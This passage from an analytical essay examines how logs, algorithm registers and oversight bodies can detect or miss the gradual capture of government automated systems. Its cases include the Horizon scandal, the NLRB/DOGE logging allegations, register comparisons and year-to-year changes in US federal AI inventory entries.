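| After July 2015 | More, but still too little to be useful evidence of remote access, both sides' experts agreed |

Between 2009 and 2019, Fujitsu staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times, or about once every working day. Very little detail emerged at the trial about what they did with it. Fujitsu's whole support unit held the role for many years, contrary to internal documents. Auditors from Ernst & Young had raised concerns about these controls by 2011, but Fujitsu did not fix the problems promptly. Separate change forms documented some remote alterations, but staff completed a fair number of the forms afterwards, and the person who raised a form often also monitored the change.

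A hash chain with outside witnesses would have exposed edits and deletions in old records. It would not have exposed a transaction inserted under the sub-postmaster's name, which would have been recorded like any other entry. To catch that, each branch would have had to sign its transactions with a secret key that Fujitsu did not hold. Signatures would not have helped against the bugs, since a branch can also sign a wrong figure.

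Horizon also had a reconciliation process, which compared its data, largely automatically, with data from the Post Office's business clients, such as banks. When the two disagreed, Fujitsu corrected the data by hand or the Post Office issued a correction to the branch, so errors in the clients' data could also cause discrepancies in a branch's accounts. Comparing two records can show that they conflict, but someone independent still has to find out which one is wrong.

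The Post Office also had an interest in not finding out. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug affecting about 40 branches. One option was for Fujitsu to write a corrected value into the accounts, but a note for the meeting warned that this could raise questions of "tampering". The same year, an internal Post Office report cautioned that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its system, it would have to halt all its prosecutions.

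English law has made computer records harder to challenge. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a common law presumption under which courts treat a computer as having worked properly until someone produces evidence that it did not. The organisation that runs the computer usually holds that evidence. The government consulted on the presumption in 2025, but the rule was still in force when the House of Lords debated it in March 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could contest a computer error without proper access to the system. Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, expected a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation.

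The presumption that logs are reliable would be very useful to a captured agency, which could prosecute a critic with its own logs and leave the critic to prove them wrong. A fairer rule might presume that logs are reliable only if the agency had lodged their hashes with an outsider before the dispute began and could show who had been able to insert entries.

### The Labor Relations Board allegations

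The National Labor Relations Board is an independent US agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked on its IT security, sent Congress a whistleblower complaint about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Trump had set up DOGE that January with a mandate for broad access to federal agencies' systems. The complaint alleged that DOGE staff had gained access to sensitive data, according to PBS News' *NLRB whistleblower claims Musk's DOGE potentially caused significant security breach* (2025).

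According to The Jackpot's *Whistleblower*, Berulis claimed that DOGE officials met the board's leaders on 3 March and demanded powerful administrator accounts exempt from the network's logging. He also claimed that these accounts could hide logs, delay their storage, send them elsewhere or remove them, which neither he nor his boss could do. IT staff who tried to set up standard security tracking were allegedly told to stay out of DOGE's way, according to the website Legis1.

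The board's acting press secretary replied that an internal review had found no evidence of a breach. Board officials told federal auditors that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, the day after the complaint and six weeks after the alleged meeting. In May the board's inspector general opened an investigation (NHPR, *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting*, 2025).

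A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026). The report covers two DOGE staff members formally assigned to the board from 16 April to 25 July 2025. They requested access to seven personnel systems, and the board created network accounts for them, but they never collected their laptops, and the sign-in logs showed no use of the accounts. GAO did not examine the weeks before 16 April, to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's investigation, so its report neither confirms nor refutes what Berulis alleged about March.

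GAO also could not verify how much access the board had given the two. In August 2025, after their assignment ended and before GAO asked to see the systems, the board deleted their accounts on the individual systems. A Wired article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), took this to mean that the records of what DOGE staff had accessed, and when, were gone. That goes further than GAO's report, which says the main network accounts survived and their logs showed no sign-ins. The inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026, according to Wired.

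If Berulis is right about the March accounts, a hash chain on the board's own logs would have revealed nothing, because the software would never have logged what those accounts did. Auditors would need a record from outside the agency, such as an internet provider's figures for data leaving the agency's network. A better arrangement would separate the power to administer a system from the power to change its logging, and would require the agency to report any new exemption from logging to an outside body immediately. For the same reason, an AI agent should never control its own logs.

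An easier precaution is to preserve the accounts of departing staff until any investigation ends. Agencies have good security reasons to shut off an account when someone leaves, but they can disable it without erasing its permissions. If the board had kept the disabled accounts until the investigations ended, GAO could have checked for itself what the two staff members had been authorised to do.

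## What registers ask and how their entries change

Few outsiders will ever see an agency's logs, so most have to rely on its register entry. How much they can learn depends on which questions the register's template includes. To notice a slow change, they also need last year's answers, which the agency may have overwritten.

### Common questions and rare ones

Most registers have fields describing what a system is, but few have fields for how anyone can challenge it. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 entries from national registers and international catalogues covering 72 countries. Das and Guha report 17 sources, although the number of pairs of sources they compared implies 16. Because wording differs between sources, they grouped the questions into 23 common fields. For example, they treated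 "human review required" and "human intervention" as the same field.

| Field | Sources that include it |
|---|---|
| System name, responsible organisation | All |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, stage of development or use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| Appeals | 1 (US) |

Some of these counts may be low. For instance, the British template also covers risk assessments, but Das and Guha do not include the UK among the registers with a risk field.

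The fields that few registers include matter most for detecting gradual capture. If a register has no appeals field, readers cannot learn from it that a department has cut off appeals. None of the 23 fields covers who can change a system's rules or thresholds, so someone could read every entry in the study without learning that control of a tool had passed to two advisers.

The US form covers 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, but the average completion rate across those fields was only 54.9%. Argentina's register has five fields and Singapore's eight, and agencies completed all of them. A long form with gaps is probably more useful for oversight than a short, complete one, even though its completion rate is lower. A journalist can ask an agency why it left the appeals field empty, but few readers will notice when a form has no appeals field.

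Registers do not seem to be converging on a common form either. Those launched within two years of each other shared slightly more fields than those launched further apart, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Two lists for the same country

Das and Guha also tested whether two lists for the same country contain the same systems. They compared national registers with two international catalogues, one of which, Public Sector Tech Watch, covers the EU and some neighbouring countries. They looked for entries with similar titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, which produced 490 possible pairs. They then checked each pair by hand and confirmed 81. These are the results for the European catalogue:

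| Country | Entries in the national register | Entries in the European catalogue | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 |

Of the catalogue's 168 Dutch entries, 159 have no confirmed counterpart in the national register, but this could have several reasons other than a failure to register systems. The Dutch register accepts simple algorithms, while Das and Guha took only AI systems from the catalogue. About nine in ten Dutch register entries describe systems in operation, whereas pilots make up about 41% of the catalogue. One list may also describe a whole project where the other describes a single tool, perhaps under a name in another language. The researchers had no complete set of true matches to check against, so they could not measure how many matches they had missed.

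The raw numbers could be misleading if used to estimate the total number of Dutch systems. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking one sample and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second. Applied to lists of 1,507 and 168 systems with 9 matches, the same method gives about 28,000 Dutch systems (1,507 × 168 ÷ 9). That estimate means very little because the method assumes that both lists are random samples of the same systems and that researchers recognise every match.

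The 159 unmatched entries are still useful because an auditor could ask each organisation whether its system exists, whether it is in the national register under another name and, if not, why not.

### Gaps in the Canadian and German entries

Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025, with 409 systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all of them in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in the register, and about 86% of the systems are tools for government employees. The entries focus on technical capabilities and time savings, and rarely explain how staff should weigh a system's output, what training staff receive or how often the system is wrong.

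Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that flags travellers and goods as high-risk, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry includes almost nothing about how border officers review the flags, so readers cannot tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or must carry out a search.

Chinook, another well-known tool, does not appear by name. Canada's immigration department has used it to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, and lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it. *Bureaucratic Silences* leaves open whether the department omitted Chinook or described it under another name. Either way, a refused visa applicant who had heard of Chinook could not look it up by name.

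The register is more informative about suppliers. Outside vendors developed about 38% of the systems, and Microsoft accounts for 46 entries. One supplier could therefore affect many public bodies at once, as with the benefits tool that some 80 Dutch municipalities share. The entries do not cover what control each department keeps over a supplier's updates.

Germany's main platform for federal AI systems listed 115 active systems in May 2026. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system analysed in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*. The platform also had no entries from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI. These omissions did not break any rules because participation is voluntary.

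The researchers checked this platform and a second one, mainly for research and industry, against a published proposal for a national register. Neither platform published any rule on when organisations must update their entries, and outsiders could not tell whether either kept earlier versions.

### Linking three years of US entries

The US federal inventory is better for studying change because the government has published consolidated files for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets the questions and collects the answers from agencies.

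| Inventory | Entries | Columns in the public file |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

The number of entries has grown because of both wider use of AI and fuller reporting, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to follow individual uses from one year to the next in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. A palimpsest is a manuscript that has been scraped clean and written over but still shows traces of the older text.

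This should have been easy, but the 2024 file had no identification numbers, those in 2023 and 2025 followed different formats, and 704 entries in 2025 had none. The researchers had to match uses mainly by name. Within each agency, they first linked entries whose titles were the same or nearly so. For the rest, they gave each possible pair a similarity score:

score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

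Each component of the score runs from 0 to 1. An algorithm then chose the best one-to-one pairing, and a researcher reviewed the pairs that scored at least 0.48 and met further conditions on their titles and descriptions. For example, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" had a title score of 0.62 and a description score of 0. The title contributed 0.45 and the bureau (the office within the agency) about 0.06, for a total of 0.51, and the researcher accepted the match. "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48, and the researcher rejected that match.

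This produced 1,332 links between 2024 and 2025, and 150 uses that the researchers could follow through all three years. About 38% of the 2024 entries therefore have no confirmed successor. Some of those uses will have ended, but agencies may have renamed, merged or split others. The gap also shows how easily an agency could hide a controversial system's history by changing its name and rewriting its description. Outsiders could not prove from the inventory that the system wasn't new.

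### Questions that disappeared

The 2024 form followed a memo from the Biden administration, and the 2025 form followed one from the Trump administration. OMB dropped a question from the 2025 form about whether the AI could, without direct human involvement, carry out a decision or action that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. In 2024, agencies answered no to this question in more than 60% of cases.

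That question bears on the first sign of gradual capture, in which software replaces officials who could refuse an order. If OMB had kept it, a change in the answer from no to yes would have shown when an agency stopped requiring a person to act. Readers must now look for signs of that change in free-text descriptions. For example, the 2024 entry for Nediser, a medical tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs, compared it to a junior radiologist who drafts reports for a senior colleague to review. The 2025 entry instead described a system that "always requires human in the loop". Das and colleagues found no stated change to the system that would explain the new wording.

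OMB also removed questions about whether people could opt out in favour of a human, whether the agency had access to the system's code and whether documentation was available for review. The documentation question had exposed a weakness, as agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries in 2024.

The newer form has some advantages. It includes the supplier's name, so a reader can look for one company across many agencies. It also has fields for the date a use began and whether the operators of high-impact systems have had training. The form provides a fixed list of AI techniques, and the share of entries that report a technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 to 99.3% in 2025.

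Agencies' use of common commercial software has become harder to track. In 2024 agencies listed each use separately. In 2025 they reported in a separate file whether they used commercial AI for any of 20 common tasks, such as summarising a long report. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. They did not have to say which offices used it, with what data or under whose supervision, so a reader cannot tell whether staff use Copilot to summarise press articles or the files on which they decide benefit claims.

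OMB had a practical reason for this change, since thousands of nearly identical entries for an office assistant would make the more important ones hard to find. But staff can start using an assistant for more serious work without anyone buying or deploying a new system. To record that shift, the form would need to require an individual entry whenever staff use a general assistant in decisions about people.

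### Uses that left the most serious category

An agency's own impact classification decides which questions it must answer. In 2024 the most serious uses were those that agencies classified as "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. OMB merged these labels into a single one, "high-impact", for 2025. It also created an intermediate label for uses that an agency had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Das and colleagues matched 272 of the most serious uses from 2024 with entries from 2025:

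| Classification in 2025 | Matched uses | Did the agency have to justify leaving the top category? |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | Not applicable |
| Presumed high-impact, but not | 16 | Yes |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No |

Of the 272 uses, 44 (about one in six) left the top category, so agencies no longer had to report on matters such as their impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. The rule is backwards because it requires the least explanation when a use moves straight to "not high-impact", which is the largest drop in scrutiny. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses that moved this way, including all those from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

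Most uses did not change status, and 13 that were in neither of the 2024 categories became "high-impact". Some of the downgrades may also be justified. But the new definition covers the same kinds of effects as the old ones, so merging the labels should not by itself have caused many downgrades.

Even the required reasons often give little information. All 32 of the Department of Justice's entries with the intermediate label used the same sentence, which restated OMB's definition. One of these entries was for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial search product. The department described its outputs identically in both years but lowered its classification. Across all agencies, 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts.

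Two offices also classified the same tool differently. PATTERN, which estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, was listed as rights-impacting in both of its 2024 entries. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. One of them may use the scores for less serious purposes, but the entries do not include a reason for the difference.

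Some agencies argue that a tool has little impact because a person decides what to do with its output. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes ELITE as an app for mapping "potential deportation targets" in an area. The federal technology news site FedScoop reports that DHS gave ELITE the intermediate label on the grounds that it produces only standardised address data, which are not a principal basis for decisions.

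Froude considers this kind of defence a fallacy, and the objection seems strong for ELITE. An address alone does not determine whether ICE deports someone, but a list of addresses can determine which streets its agents visit and whom they meet there. Software that selects the cases officials examine can direct how they use their power without making any final decision.

### Answers that agencies overwrote

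Agencies can also replace a good answer with a worse one or leave it blank. Das and colleagues compared answers only where an agency had to reply in both years, so that a change in the rules would not look like a loss of information. When they checked whether agencies had said if a system used personally identifiable information, 102 of the 485 matched uses had gained an answer in 2025 and 90 had lost one.

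Most of the changes came from two departments. The Department of Justice, which accounted for 100 of the gains, left this question blank in 2024 for every entry that required an answer and answered it for all of them in 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which accounted for 76 of the losses, did almost the opposite. This suggests the changes had more to do with how each department filled in its form than with the systems themselves.

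The entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, a tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs, lost much of its detail between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 entry listed the data behind the score, from laboratory results to social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model. In 2025 the department left the questions about data, demographic features and personal information blank, so someone who read only that entry would not know that the model had ever used race.

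An answer may be missing because OMB removed the question, the agency reclassified the use so that the question no longer applied, officials left the field blank, or the system itself changed. Only the last involves a change in what the government does with AI, but someone who reads only the latest file cannot tell which of the four happened.

When departments routinely leave parts of their register entries blank, deliberate omissions are harder to notice, just as any Dutch municipality with something to hide is harder to notice among the many that publish nothing. A sudden blank from a department that usually completes its entries carefully would be much more suspicious.

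### Hurricane Score

ICE first deployed Hurricane Score in February 2019. The tool gave a score from one to five to noncitizens who were living in the community, not in detention, while the authorities processed their cases. A higher score meant that the person was more likely to abscond. ICE acknowledged that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for someone. Das and colleagues compared the tool's 2024 and 2025 entries:

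| Subject | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives only |
| Demographic features | Included country of origin | Did not include country of origin |
| Contesting an outcome | An established process for fallback and escalation | No appeal, because the law precludes one |

The 2025 entry also described the score as "one of many factors" in managing a case. It did not explain any of these changes or mention the earlier account.

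The later entry may omit country of origin because developers removed it from the model, which might have made the tool less likely to treat people differently because of where they came from. Officials may also have corrected a mistake in the 2024 entry, or stopped listing a feature that the model still used. An auditor could determine which explanation is right by comparing the software versions and inputs in the tool's logs, if ICE kept them.

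The change in the answer about appeals is also hard to interpret because OMB reworded the question. In 2024 it asked about a process for fallback and escalation, and in 2025 about an appeal process. ICE could have had an internal procedure for reviewing disputed scores but no formal appeal, in which case both answers would be true. Or it could have abolished the procedure. The difference would matter a great deal to someone whose reporting requirements had just become stricter.

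DHS then retired the tool, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which covers the department's July 2026 inventory update. The article gives no official reason, and DHS did not respond to a request for comment before publication. A Brookings Institution researcher guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. ICE may still be scoring people with another system, but readers would need a link from the old entry to the new one to know that.

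### Changes between annual inventories

The July update changed other entries too, six months after DHS had published its 2025 inventory. OMB had told agencies to meet minimum safeguards for high-impact uses by 3 April 2026 or stop using them safely. These are some of the changes that FedScoop found:

| Tool | Change in July 2026 | Explanation or safeguards in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (border agency) | From high-impact to the intermediate label | No reason. The agency erased its earlier answers about safeguards |
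| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Back to a pilot, though DHS dated its operation from September 2025 | No reason. ICE deleted the safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress" |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | From "pre-deployment" to "deployed", with a start date of June 2025 | The supplier, the risks and the measures against them |
| AskTSA (airport security agency) | Entry deleted, though the tool had been in use since December 2024 | No reason |
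| Answer Engine (airport security agency) | Up to high-impact | No reason for the upgrade, but new answers about safeguards |

The border agency's change is the most worrying. The agency had already answered the questions about safeguards, so it could have left those answers online with no extra work. The licence plate tool's new status also reduced its obligations, because OMB exempts high-impact pilots from the minimum safeguards if they meet certain conditions, including limits on scale and duration.

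ICE used the translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. The corrected entry is much better than the old one, and DHS deserves some credit for revising its inventory between annual releases. But someone who saw only the new entry would not learn how long the old one had been wrong.

#### What audits of the inventory have found

Federal auditors have found errors in these inventories for years. In December 2023, GAO recommended that 15 agencies add missing information to their inventories and align their data with federal guidance. Two months later, GAO reported that DHS had listed two AI uses in cybersecurity, but officials admitted that one was not AI. An inventory can therefore wrongly include systems as well as omit them.

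The results of later checks depended on what reviewers looked for. In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for transparency. An inventory can fill every required field and still leave the public unable to judge a tool's risks. An audit of the current fields alone would miss most of what happened to Hurricane Score, because each of its entries makes sense on its own.

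The number of entries is also uncertain. In 2026 the FBI's most senior AI official said the bureau had 139 approved AI uses, which FedScoop reported was more than double the number in its public inventory. The FBI may not have broken a rule, because the 2025 form lets agencies report common commercial software without a separate entry for each use. But a congressional committee could ask the bureau to explain the difference.

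Agencies may also change the rules behind their entries. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Wilkinson (2026) reported in October that DHS's chief AI officer could now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even for prohibited uses. The 2025 inventory form has no separate field for such a waiver, so one official could exempt a tool from a requirement without the public entry clearly showing it.

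### Keeping the old versions

Das and colleagues recommend that every use keep the same public identifier for as long as it exists, with links to any use that replaces it, merges with it or splits off from it. Old answers and retired entries should stay visible, with the dates when they applied. OMB should also publish a log of changes to its questions, so readers can tell when an answer disappeared because OMB dropped the question.

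They also want agencies to explain every move into or out of the most serious category. Suppose the city lowered the classification of Income Check, the invented welfare tool. A note that followed their advice might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | WEL-0012, the same since January 2025 |
| Change | Impact classification lowered from high to medium |
| In force from | 1 June 2026 |
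| Published on | 3 June 2026 |
| What changed | The city's criteria. The software and its rules are the same |
| Evidence | Review of appeals from 2025 |
| Responsible office | Department of Welfare |

A councillor who read this note could ask why the same software now deserved less scrutiny, and could request the review of appeals. The words "classification updated" alone would not help much. The department could still lie about its reasons, but an auditor could check its dated explanation against the logs.

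The note has two dates because the register may record a change long after it happened. Database designers call a record that keeps both dates bitemporal. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* describes a proposal for a German national register that would keep both dates for all of its data. For the ICE translation tool, the dates would be June 2025, when ICE began to use it, and July 2026, when the public inventory first listed it as deployed. With both dates for every entry, an auditor could measure how late each agency reports and look for agencies where the delays are growing.

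Das and colleagues also want public files to distinguish between kinds of missing answer, such as a blank that breaks the rules, an update in progress, a question that no longer applies and an answer withheld by law. That would make it easier to tell accidental gaps from deliberate ones. They would replace general assurances about human oversight with details, including when a review takes place, what evidence the reviewer receives, and whether the reviewer has the time and authority to reject the output.

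Most of this takes little work, since ordinary software can store old versions of a table automatically. The harder problem is that the agency under scrutiny usually controls the website. Outsiders can get around this by keeping their own copies, much as an outsider who has received a log's latest hash can expose later changes to the log. In an earlier case, FedScoop used a copy on the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, to show that the Department of Homeland Security had only recently added the tool RelativityOne to its inventory. The Department of Transportation deleted a reference from its inventory while FedScoop was still reporting the story.

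Since February 2025, Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about how they use AI. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), University of Sydney researchers found many of these statements hard to locate and uneven in quality, and found none for 30 bodies that might fall under the policy. The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the policy, considers those 30 bodies out of scope. It runs a central register of the statements but publishes no version history for them.

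ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, hosts an independent tracker that fills this gap. Ben Swift began it on 11 November 2025 while attending a senator's launch of the government's AI plan for the public service. A program now visits every agency's statement each day, saves a copy and records any change in the wording. By 12 June 2026 it was following 112 statements and had logged 436 changes. It also measures how much of each statement matches other agencies' text or a standard template, which would help readers spot repeated justifications like the one the US Department of Justice used.

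The tracker has limits that matter for studying capture. It missed the statements' first nine months, so it cannot recover anything agencies rewrote before November 2025. The statements also describe an agency's use of AI in general, so a change to a single system may not affect the wording. Redesigned websites and blocks on automated visitors can introduce errors, and the project advises readers to check the original statements. Even so, an agency that quietly rewords its statement can no longer assume that nobody kept the old text.

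## Who reads the records and what follows

An old copy of a register entry is useful only if someone compares it with the new one and can make the agency explain the difference. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways such scrutiny begins. In "police patrol" oversight, a legislature inspects agencies on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and mostly waits until one of them does.

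McCubbins and Schwartz answered the charge that the US Congress neglected oversight by arguing that it had rationally chosen fire alarms over police patrols. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of graduate students' notes, one reason is that laws state their goals so vaguely that violations are hard to spot until someone objects. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds that routine monitoring takes time and wins members few votes, while fire alarms make headlines.

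People can learn from a register that a tool exists and where to complain about it, so registers mainly support fire-alarm oversight. Logs mainly support patrols, since only an inspector with legal access can sample a thousand cases and check them. Inspectors can also use registers to choose which tools to examine, and they need logs to test complaints.

Fire alarms are a weak defence against gradual capture. They work only if someone suffers harm and connects it with the software. If Income Check, the hypothetical welfare tool, refers a union member for investigation, the member may blame bad luck. Legislators may also ignore the alarm. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that members of Congress respond only when they have an electoral reason to. Patrols can catch changes that nobody has complained about, but the government under inspection often controls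 the inspectors' budget.

### What each reader can see, demand and order

Powers differ between countries. In the Netherlands they are roughly these:

| Reader | Can see | Can demand | Can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | The entry, and decisions about themselves | Reasons, and an answer to a complaint | Nothing |
| Journalists and civil society groups | The entry, leaks, and what affected people show them | Documents under freedom of information law | Nothing |
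| Ombudsmen | Complaints from many people | Cooperation with an investigation | Nothing, but they can report to elected politicians |
| Legislators | What ministers and auditors report | Answers, documents and testimony | Changes to laws and budgets |
| Audit offices | Internal files and systems | Information from the bodies they audit | Nothing, but they can recommend changes |
| Regulators | Evidence relevant to the law they enforce | Documents and access | Fines or an end to an unlawful practice, depending on the regulator |
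| Courts | Evidence in the case before them | Further evidence from the parties | Annulment of a decision, or compensation |

The readers who can most easily see a register have the least power to act on it. Residents cannot tell from an entry whether the tool affected their own case. Civil society participants in the Avola study by de Troya and colleagues thought freedom of information requests would be too difficult for most citizens, and that mainly experts and journalists would use them.

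Journalists often learn of a system after someone inside the government has dealt with it. In 2023 Dutch broadcasters revealed that the UWV, the employee benefits agency, had used secret cookies and website visitors' IP addresses to estimate which claimants were abroad. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that this led to 3,600 investigations. The agency had stopped the project earlier that year, after government lawyers advised that it broke privacy law. This internal check worked, but it would be much less reliable if the people running the project also chose the lawyers.

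Regulators can impose penalties, but a fine means less when a public body pays it. The Dutch tax office kept a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters that may have held up to 250,000 names, according to DutchNews.nl's *Up to 250,000 names were on tax office's fraud 'black list'* (2021). The data protection authority later fined the office €3.7 million (DutchNews.nl, 2022). Such fines go to the treasury, so the state was in effect paying itself. An order to stop using a system would probably deter officials more.

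### Do watchdogs find registers useful?

*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) draws on 33 policy documents and in-depth interviews with 27 people in the Netherlands. Some interviewees came from public organisations that publish register entries, and others from oversight authorities and societal watchdogs that might use them. Nieuwenhuizen found that the organisations disclosed information selectively, and that neither the authorities nor the watchdogs found the registers useful.

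*AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) reports interim results from 20 interviews with six responsible managers, seven people from oversight authorities and seven from watchdogs. Interviewees complained that registers had no clear goal or intended audience, and that nobody monitored them. One recalled that registers were originally meant to let citizens check for unlawful discrimination, but thought this aim had become so diluted that nobody could say what information it required. Another feared that a register would become "a kind of token gesture" without the money and commitment to keep it up to date.

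The national register was less than a year old at the time of that presentation, so its growth since then may have resolved some of the complaints. Who the registers are for seems harder to settle. De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's audit office still could not say in 2024 whom the city's register was meant to inform. According to the summary in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Nieuwenhuizen proposes writing for intermediaries such as watchdogs if the goal is outside scrutiny.

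Nieuwenhuizen also found that registers may benefit the organisations themselves, because civil servants completing an entry have to consider whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a "disciplining effect" and concludes that registers are currently a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", though not a meaningful tool for transparency.

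The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets seems to fit both findings. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), its staff say that registration forced them to decide what counted as an algorithm and led them to expand their internal list. They had published 15 entries, but described some algorithms only in broad terms, without details of sources or specific methods, so that the companies they regulate could not exploit the information. The source is an interview with an enthusiastic participant on a government website, so it is weak evidence that the algorithms themselves improved.

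Having to fill in a register entry could still slow a capture. An official who must record a tool's legal basis, and cannot find one, has a reason to object. But whether the official does so depends on their independence, and a group that controlled the agency could give the form to someone loyal to it.

### Possible harms behind one entry

De Troya and colleagues examined how much intermediaries could add to one entry, for the welfare tool Avola. Six of the study's eight participants joined mapping workshops, two each from the municipality, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups. The researchers had drawn a preliminary map of the system, mostly from the entry, and printed it on a large sheet. Participants worked on it alone for 40 minutes and then together for 40 more, adding missing people, institutions and questions.

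The researchers merged the six maps and analysed the result with a method from industrial safety engineering, which looks for ways in which the controls meant to prevent harm could fail. They arrived at four scenarios:

| Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A caseworker takes the final decision | Avola uses out-of-date personal data, and the caseworker trusts the result because the tool "implements the law" |
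| Residents can complain | Each complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, and nobody looks for patterns across complaints |
| The ombudsman can investigate | The internal assessment mentions legal tests of the software but does not describe them |
| Watchdogs can go to court | The municipality has no error figures that they could use as evidence |

These are potential failures. The researchers did not observe anyone losing benefits in this way and found no evidence that Avola had violated fundamental rights. Participants worked from a map that included public information beyond the entry, and the researchers also used staff interviews and the internal rights assessment in their final analysis. The study is therefore better evidence of what informed people can ask than of what an ordinary reader would notice.

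The complaints scenario matters most for capture. If the city used Income Check against members of one union, each of them might complain, and each complaint might go back to a different caseworker. Each caseworker would see only one disputed claim, so nobody would notice that the people complaining all belonged to the same union.

The ombudsman staff added the least to the maps. They were more interested in how a tool affects a person than in how its parts fit together. One of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

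### Nine algorithms examined from inside

Auditors with access to an agency's systems can find problems that outside readers cannot. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms, both simple and complex, against basic requirements it had developed the year before. Six failed at least one requirement.

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This may be the audit's most important result for gradual capture, because an organisation that doesn't know who has access to a system will struggle to notice when someone else takes control of it. Registers generally don't cover staff access, and these six organisations could not have reported it accurately if they did.

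Outsourcing caused similar problems. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data contracted out the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm assessed passport photo quality correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias.

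The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", but could only urge the responsible minister to make them address the risks. The audit covered nine algorithms, too few to estimate how common such failures are across the government. Audits this thorough can cover only a handful of systems, so it matters which ones auditors choose, and a register with accurate impact classifications would help them decide.

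### How the childcare benefits scandal came to light

The scandal that led to the Dutch national register emerged slowly, as people outside the tax office raised and investigated complaints. In 2014 the office stopped the childcare benefits of several hundred parents who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, which it suspected of fraud. The lawyer Eva González Pérez took up their cases. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then pursued the story, while the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for documents. A parliamentary committee published damning findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

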